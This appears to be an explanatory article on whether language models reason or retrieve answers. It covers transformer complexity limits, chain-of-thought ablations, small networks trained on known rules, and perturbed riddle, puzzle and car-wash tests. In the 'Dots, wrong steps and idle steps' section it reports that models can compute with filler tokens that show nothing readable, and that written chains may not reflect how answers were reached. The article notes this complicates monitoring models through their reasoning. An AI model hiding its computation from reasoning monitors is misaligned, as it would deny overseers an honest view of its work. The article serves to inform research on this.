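| About n² | Also whether one can get from one point to another through a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

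Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. Under this theory, a short chain of steps adds almost nothing to what a model can compute, but a model that writes out a long chain can work as a general-purpose computer.

Even the last row excludes some problems. One is the general form of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, which is outside P unless P = NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) confirms that whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December. This limit applies to every computer, so it isn't a weakness of language models in particular.

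The constructions behind the left side of the formula are idealised. They use attention that averages perfectly over selected tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly modified version of a standard component. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes probably takes too much computation to be practical. The need for steps is harder to avoid. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that in some problems in mathematics, physical simulation and decision-making, each step depends on the one before, so adding more processors in parallel helps little. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to the same parallelism that made transformers practical to train at scale, and predicts that equally parallel designs will share it.

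### What a network could compute and what training finds

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. Millière and Buckner distinguish evidence about untrained models, such as proofs about their architecture, from evidence about trained ones. Experiments by He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, show how much the two can differ.

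He and colleagues trained small transformers to work out the combined result of long sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so counting swaps could not help narrow down the answer and a random guess would be right 1.67 per cent of the time. Models that wrote the running result after every element were right every time, at every length up to 128. More than 10²²⁷ sequences of that length exist, so the models cannot have been looking up whole problems. When the experimenters replaced the finished chain of results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. This measured fall does not depend on the unproved assumption about circuits behind the theoretical prediction of pure guessing.

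Models trained to answer without a chain did well on short sequences and then collapsed, even though training had shown them the correct running result at every position:

| Layers | Elements tracked correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The limit is real, but it depends on the number of layers. The theorem shows that any fixed number of layers eventually fails as the input gets longer, but not that this happens at lengths that matter in practice, and large models have far more than eight layers. Skipping steps did not work either. Models trained to write only every second or fourth result never did better than guessing.

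A shallow circuit can combine a different set of 60 operations perfectly, so in theory a model could score 100 per cent on them without writing out steps. The trained models got a quarter of the 128-element sequences right, because they had learned only the part of the answer that can be found by counting. A proof that a network *could* do something is therefore weak evidence that a given model does it.

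Large general-purpose models can also fail at tasks that their design allows them to do. In a study by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models, open reasoning models from Alibaba with up to 32 billion weights, were given the 60-rearrangement task in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object and stated how each rotation changed each one. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62 per cent right with four rotations and 29 per cent with eight. A four-layer network trained for this task does it perfectly. The transformer design allows the larger model to do the same, but it had not learned to do so reliably.

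### Dots, wrong steps and idle steps

Three studies described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* seem to show that the content of a model's written steps does not matter, even if long procedures require such steps.

In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Circuit theory helps explain this. Extra dots give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, which can help with tasks such as comparing many pairs of numbers. But the dots are the same whatever the network has just computed, so they cannot carry a result into the next forward pass. He and colleagues describe this as extra width without extra depth, and in their experiments filler did not help with combining rearrangements. The Pfau study shows that a model can do useful work that appears nowhere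 in its text, which complicates efforts to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

Kambhampati's group reported in 2025 that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when they replaced all its correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones. They also found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and then gave the right answer. The task may have needed little or no written working at the sizes tested, or the tokens may have carried useful information unrelated to their ordinary meaning. The theorems allow the second possibility because they require only that the chain carry information, not that a person be able to read it. William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." On either explanation, a sensible-looking chain is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

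The third study, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley (2025), looked at leading open reasoning models on benchmark mathematics questions. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the models' steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and cutting out half of them barely hurt performance. The other 40 to 70 per cent had some effect. A step can also serve a purpose without changing the answer, as when a careful person checks a sum that turns out to be right.

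Removing the whole chain, by contrast, greatly reduces accuracy. A study by He and colleagues let Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 finish their chains, then altered the chains and forced an immediate answer. When filler replaced the chain, the four models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 questions from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. With only the first half of its chain, it answered 33 per cent of those questions correctly, close to the 38 per cent of cases in which that half already contained the answer.

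Shuffling the sentences in the model's chain of reasoning lowered its score by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling individual tokens did as much harm as deleting the chain. The sentence shuffle came after the model had finished writing. By then one of the sentences usually stated the answer, and a model can find a stated answer in a single pass. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the model could have written that sentence without the ones before it, so it doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is irrelevant.

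All these tests used models that outsiders could inspect and alter, many of them small. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on the strongest systems. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings on smaller open models may not apply to them. Figures like "30 to 60 per cent" may differ in the strongest systems, but the circuit theorems still apply because they hold for a transformer of any fixed depth.

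### Retrieval with cues, or reasoning

Kambhampati explains these findings by extending his idea of approximate retrieval. He proposes that a reasoning model produces text that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as a person mumbles half-related words to jog their memory, rather than working through a problem and recording its progress. Related words may help, but almost any text that triggers the right answer will do. Training on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, supplies more examples of what steps look like and rewards the combinations that lead to correct results. He calls this a working hypothesis and does not deny that the models solve hard problems.

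This view accounts for wrong steps that do no harm. It can also explain the large drop in performance when He and colleagues delete a chain of steps, since that deletes the cues too. But one of Kambhampati's reasons for it doesn't always hold. He finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step, because that is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". He may be right about familiar kinds of problem, but for the cups, writing the steps is easier. Each written step needs one line from a table of 1,200, while guessing the final order of a long list directly needs either an impossibly large table or a shallow method that most theorists think does not exist.

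Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects this view entirely. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had relied on outside software, Bubeck answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and said that OpenAI had released its chain of thought. The company actually released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers cannot use it to check whether the original steps led to the solution. A new proof is evidence that the model did not retrieve a stored answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model did not retrieve many smaller pieces, which is closer to what Kambhampati means.

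The two views should lead to different predictions about problems that need long exact procedures. Kambhampati holds that a model can follow steps only as far as its training has prepared it to, a limit he calls the inference horizon. In his view, more training extends this limit without teaching the model the procedure itself. He thinks Apple's 2025 puzzle study exposed the limit, while Bubeck attributes the study's results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. If Bubeck is right, a model that has understood the rule for one swap should apply it as well to the thousandth swap as to the tenth.

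A falling score is not enough to settle this, because occasional slips add up over many swaps just as they do over the columns of a long sum. The test is whether errors *per step* become more common on longer problems. The Qwen3-32B scores allow a rough estimate, assuming errors are independent. A score of 62 per cent on four rotations implies about 89 per cent accuracy on each, and 29 per cent on eight implies about 86 per cent. At that second rate, the model should have solved about 16 per cent of the problems with twelve rotations, but it solved at most 7.5 per cent.

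That looks like a horizon, though a surprisingly close one for a model of that size. Another possible cause is the longer prompt. Each new rotation added its own list of 60 outcomes, which probably made the right line harder to find.

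## Small networks trained on data whose rules are known

When a large model answers a question correctly, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it worked the answer out or had seen it in training, because they don't know what was in the training text. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a small network from scratch on data they generate themselves. They then know the rule behind the data and every example the network saw, and can test the network on cases they left out. The internal computations of a small network are also easier to study than those of a large model.

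### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of moves does not state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights, to predict the next move in 20 million random games. Each square was an arbitrary token, and nothing indicated which squares were neighbours. In games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

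To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was only 0.02 per cent. The network can't have been recalling whole games, but it could still have relied on familiar parts of games, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

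Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, which are small, separate classifiers trained to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. The best probe misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights. That probe was nonlinear; simpler, linear probes did poorly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that later work found a closely related representation that a linear probe can read.

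A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also ran a causal test. They altered the network's internal numbers until the probe reported that one square had changed, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network used this representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the new predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Those positions never appeared in training, so this is good evidence that the network computes legal moves from a representation of the board.

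That representation may not be complete. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also trained networks on Othello games and then gave them small new tasks. A network trained to output the whole board often got discs wrong, but in such cases its board often had the same legal moves as the real one. On other new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The two studies are compatible, because the causal test measured only legal moves. Training a network to predict legal moves rewards it only for tracking the aspects of the board that those moves depend on.

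### Addition on a circle

Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on part of the table of answers for a modular operation and tested them on the rest. One network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking".

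Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs had one layer and roughly 230,000 weights, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It reached nearly 100 per cent on the remaining sums by the following method:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
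2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because going past the end of the circle leads back to its beginning.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
4. It does this on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

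Adding 100 and 50 modulo 113, which gives 37, shows why one circle isn't enough. On a circle with k = 1, 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. With the network's five circles weighted equally, 37 has a total score of 5 and 38 has a total of about −2.

Removing the internal signals for these five circles made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while removing all the other frequencies from its output reduced its loss by 70 per cent. In Shea's terms, the network mixes both kinds of step. It has memorised where each of the 113 numbers belongs on each circle, which is content-specific, but it combines the angles in the same way for every pair of numbers.

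The network developed its method gradually, although its score on unseen sums seemed to improve suddenly. It memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular method, while its score on new sums barely moved. The score jumped only when the memorised answers faded. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all weights and so gives an advantage to solutions that need smaller ones. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure.

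This gives the compression argument part of what it lacked, a feature of ordinary training that can favour a compact procedure over a table of answers. It can't be the only such feature, because Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay. This kind of pressure also doesn't always succeed. On one more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks only memorised the training examples, even when given 95 per cent of the table.

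A network can learn a rule without a long delay, and the delay also occurs in tasks that have no such rule. Both groups found that the delay shrank or disappeared when they trained the network on more of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated it in arithmetic and produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules.

### Following a chain of assignments

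A short computer program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j. Finding the value of w means following the chain from w to j to k to 2, whatever the letters and numbers are. Critics have long doubted that neural networks could learn to do this without a built-in mechanism for it.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 such programs. Each program had 16 assignments and a question whose answer was one to four links away. Other chains served as distractions.

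The network went through three stages. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56 per cent because it had learned to guess the number on the first or second line, which is a good guess because long chains often begin near the top of a program. Its accuracy stayed near that level for thousands of steps before rising to more than 99.9 per cent on 49,000 test programs. The researchers showed, by altering the network's internal numbers, that it now passed the value along the chain from one line to the next. Runs from five other random starting points went through the same stages.

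The general method worked on chains of up to 13 links, more than three times the longest in training. But the network also kept using its first-line shortcut wherever that had worked in training. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, although the general method could have handled them.

### Multiplication and written steps

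Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, got a very different result with multiplication. They took GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on about 1.8 million products of numbers with up to four digits. It became almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained to write out every step of long multiplication. Hoping for grokking, the researchers continued training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, but saw no improvement outside the practised range.

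The errors resembled those produced by the rules of thumb for addition. GPT-3 often got a product's first digit, last digit and rough size right. These can be found without the full calculation. The last digit, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The model was also more likely to be right when the training data contained the same partial calculations. In one setting that its training had not covered, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed written working that contained a mistake, which suggests that it reached many of those answers some other way.

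Dziri and colleagues also prove that small errors accumulate until long calculations almost always fail. But a model that used the right method and occasionally made mistakes in carrying would also fail at long sums, so the pattern of errors is better evidence of the model's method than the failures alone.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested step-by-step written reasoning in networks trained from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. The task used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the network had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

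On familiar combinations, the networks were right every time. On new ones, the steps and the answers came apart:

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move, move | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except replace, replace | Replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only replace and move, in one order | The same two in the other order | 0% | 100% |

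In the top two rows, the networks did the first operation correctly and then apparently finished as they would have for a familiar combination. In the bottom row, they seem to have followed the familiar order. That made the intermediate string wrong, but the answer was still right because these two operations give the same result in either order. Networks trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

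These failures fit the limiting reading well, but the training data did little to favour the correct rule over simpler ones. If every string has four letters, "write four letters" and "write as many letters as the question has" make identical predictions. The networks also quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when it made up only about 0.015 per cent of the examples in further training, so they may already have had most of what they needed to handle it.

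Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it supports their conclusion less than the experiments do. They show that the loss on test questions is at most the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a small term for sampling error. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training examples, from 0 to 1. For strings of a length that never appeared in training, Δ is 1, so the upper limit is at least twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with any result on such strings, from complete failure to perfect success.

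### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that learned to make accurate predictions could learn the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions (20 billion tokens). It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's law, under which force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not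 depend on distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and two tokens for neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as any others. Even after training, its internal map of space was badly distorted, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise, so that the networks learned to correct small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could see, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside it:

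| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network is given many past positions, it appears to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When it is given only two, it can't fit an ellipse, and it computes something very close to the force instead. These results come from probes, without a causal test like the one for Othello, so they show that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

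The ellipse method also predicted later positions more accurately, because noise affects it less. The network was trained to predict ordinary orbits, and ellipses work very well for that. Newton's law becomes valuable for other problems, such as predicting the path of a planet between two suns. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in such unfamiliar situations.

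### What decides which method a network learns

Transformers trained on the same data can all reach near-zero loss and still learn different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, October 2026). The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All of them learned to sort 16 numbers with near-zero loss. Some relied on one attention layer and failed on longer lists, while others used both layers and sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

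Cases that were rare in training explain this result. Longer lists drawn from the same range of numbers contain more numbers that are close together, such as 250 and 251. The one-layer method could not sort even short lists of consecutive numbers, but random lists of 16 almost never exposed this weakness. The two-layer method handled small gaps well. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solution did better on longer lists, so more elaborate methods do not always generalise better.

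Networks can keep using a shortcut because training does little to replace a method that already works. In early versions of the programs Wu and colleagues designed, there were fewer distracting chains, and networks could succeed by choosing the value at the end of the longest chain. The networks learned to follow the right chain only after the researchers changed the data so that the shortcut no longer worked.

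Variety helps for the same reason, but the examples must vary in whatever the rule has to handle. Training on all 456,976 possible four-letter strings cannot teach a network what to do with a fifth letter. Wu and colleagues trained a network on a mix of chains with one to four links, and it could then follow chains of 13. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) tests the effect more directly, in models trained by reward. The researchers kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, and changed only whether the other problems included easier ones. Including easier problems substantially raised accuracy on the hardest ones. Variety isn't always necessary, though, since the better sorting networks were trained only on lists of 16.

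Whether a network appears to have learned a rule can depend on how long it is trained. After 14,000 steps, the network in the variable-assignment experiment used shallow shortcuts and was right 56 per cent of the time. By the end of training, at about 105,000 steps, it had a general method. Failure after a fixed amount of training is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn a rule, although a network trained on multiplication still failed after 420,000 steps.

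It is harder to judge how much the number of steps in a problem matters, because that number alone does not separate the successes from the failures. Multiplication takes many more steps than modular addition, and GPT-3 did worse as the calculations became longer and wider. But the string networks failed on problems with only two steps, while the variable-assignment network succeeded with 13.

### From small networks to large models

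The successes are evidence against any claim that prediction can teach a network only surface statistics. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next token, and it formed a usable representation of the board. Large models begin with the same kind of training, so this argument applies to them too, but finding out what they have learned is much harder. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one tiny network trained on one task, and they warn that larger models have many more circuits, which solve much harder problems.

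The failures are harder to generalise to large models. A network that has seen only four-letter strings differs greatly from a model trained on text with words of every length. To address this, Zhao and colleagues trained two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on their string problems and found similar failures. But further training on a narrow task can teach a model to rely on shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that was trained on questions about what characters in a story believe, using data that contained shortcuts. Its score on questions of that type rose from 49.5 per cent to over 93, while its score on a harder test of the same ability fell from 38.5 per cent to below 33. A model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern. So when a large model fails after narrow training, as GPT-3 did with multiplication,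 the cause may be that training rather than the limits of what the model had learned before.

The variable-assignment network is probably the most useful guide to what large models might be like. Its method combined a shortcut with a general procedure, and the shortcut could not be seen from its test score of 99.9 per cent. The researchers could find it because they had written the programs and knew that answers tended to appear near the top. For a model trained on trillions of words, nobody has a complete list of the regularities that happened to hold in the training text, so nobody knows in advance which changes to a question would break those regularities.

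## Familiar test questions changed in small ways

Researchers can guess at a pattern in a large model's training text, change a well-known question so that it no longer fits the pattern, and see whether the model's score drops. Changing the names and numbers in a word problem should make little difference if the model solves it by working out the quantities, but might lower the score if the model is recalling a similar problem.

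Some tests change a problem's surface details but not its structure, while others change one premise so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, leaving the rest of the problem looking the same. Changing a premise is usually more revealing, because the pattern-recognition account then predicts that the model will give the old answer, not just that it will score lower.

Scores can also drop because bigger numbers make a sum harder for anyone, a hasty edit leaves the question unclear, or a long solution exceeds the model's output limit. Good studies therefore test people on both the original and changed questions, and look at which wrong answers the models give.

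### Early results

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed a background assumption in each of eleven familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to add in base nine and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 did much worse on the changed versions, although it still got a fair number right. Simple control questions suggested that it usually understood the new assumption, so unclear wording was not the main cause. But as with the carrying system in base eight, these failures may show only that GPT-4's skills are narrow, not that it had stored the answers.

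*Embers of Autoregression* (2024), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, kept the task the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. Decoding letter by letter takes the same steps in both cases, so GPT-4 must have relied partly on what sounded plausible. McCoy's group later found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded far better but still did worse on unlikely messages.

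Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), most models lost a little accuracy, but GPT-4o barely changed, falling from 95.2 to 94.9 per cent. The researchers also added a remark with no bearing on the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. These remarks reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65 per cent, and even o1-preview, an early version of o1, lost 17.5 per cent.

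Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all the numbers usually works in the training text. It fails here, and a model that had learned this shortcut would make the subtraction mistake. A pupil might make the same mistake for the same reason, but the study had no human comparison group to show how often.

### Apple's puzzles

Another Apple team, which also included Mirzadeh, made problems longer without changing their rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, used four puzzles whose size can grow while a program checks every move:

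- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces on a single line must change sides.
- In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is present.
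- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered without a chain of thought. The chain of thought gave no advantage on small puzzles and helped considerably on medium ones, but both kinds of model failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt hardly helped.

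Alex Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the study's river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the study had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. He also objected that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that some models had said they were cutting the list of moves short. When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

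The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length applies only to the largest towers. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, but ten take only 1,023, which is perhaps 10,000 tokens and well within the limit of 64,000, and the models were already failing by ten disks. The program doesn't prove much either, because many textbooks contain a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, and Kambhampati would expect a model to retrieve it.

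The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because occasional slips add up here as they do in long sums. A player who got one move in a hundred wrong would finish only 28 per cent of seven-disk towers and almost no ten-disk ones. A comparison between puzzles is more telling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within a few moves in a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river puzzles are rare on the web. That fits the pattern-recognition account, but river crossings also require trying alternatives, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows mechanically from the one before.

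A later rerun, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Reasoning models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work through the moves in stages.

Newer models may have overcome this problem. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but he gave no scores. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had published findings similar to Apple's, told the magazine that the important question is whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it.

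### Riddles with the trick taken out

Riddles suit this kind of test because the web is full of them and their answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version, they catch four fish and have one each because there are four people.

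Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults at Princeton University answered six questions each:

| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In 90.8 per cent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, models had looked for a trick. Added difficulty cannot explain these errors, since people found the altered versions much easier than the originals.

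To check how well the models knew the original riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40 per cent of each one and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Across the models, when a model remembered a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version, as one would expect if it were answering from memory.

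However, a model that has memorised a riddle's stock answer can evidently still answer correctly when a change to the riddle makes that answer wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it got 86 per cent of the altered ones right, compared with 34.6 per cent for Claude.

Some of the altered questions are odd. In one, a girl is holding and reading an open book, and the model has to say how she is using it. The expected answer is that she is reading it. Anyone who assumes the question has a point may look for a hidden meaning, and chatbot users rarely ask such things in earnest. The scoring partly allowed for this by accepting any inventive answer that made logical sense. A larger limitation is that none of the models used a chain of thought. The prompt asked for a definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the study measured the models' immediate answers.

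### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that 11 models correctly chose driving on a single try, and only five did so ten times out of ten.

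A right answer may not be informative either, because a model might say "drive" because the car has to be there or because driving is its usual choice. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by changing the purpose of the trip so that the person can walk, as when they are going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

They began by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and comparing the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive". The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, although distance should have made no difference if a model had accounted for the need to have the car there. That need only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and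 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It was right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

This is about the clearest evidence a behavioural test can give that the models weigh up surface cues. It applies only to immediate answers, though, because the researchers made the models choose before writing anything else.

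For a wider test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp reverses the sensible choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version. The models could reason as they normally would. The score, called selectivity, is

S = P(cautious choice when it is needed) − P(cautious choice when it is not).

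A model that always makes the cautious choice gets every question of the usual kind right and has a selectivity of zero.

| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, though the human figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the test questions. Most of the models' errors were unnecessary caution, which ordinary scoring would have missed. Some of this caution reflects a difference in taste rather than a failure to understand. For example, driving to buy a gift card is wasteful, but it works. Walking to have new tyres fitted doesn't work, because the car has to be there, yet the models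 chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average. Questions that require bringing an object along were still the hardest kind for most of the models.

The model usually has access to the fact it misses. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a prompt made a model write down the situation and the task before choosing how to travel. In all 17 trials it got right, it had described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash. In the three it got wrong, its description had put the person first. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the prompt in effect told the model to lead with its conclusion. The model wrote "Short answer: Walk" and, a few lines later, explained that the car had to be driven there.

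So a failure may come from committing to an answer too early, as one would expect if written steps carry information from one forward pass to the next. This does not mean better prompts will fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts of this sort on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, left DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the usual questions almost unchanged but made it needlessly cautious in a further 31 per cent of cases.

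### Intelligence as the ability to learn new skills

Changing an old question always leaves some doubt about how much of the new one is familiar. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed starting from unfamiliar tasks instead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill from intelligence. A program can become very good at chess by playing millions of games, but its skill then reflects how much practice it had. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

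difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

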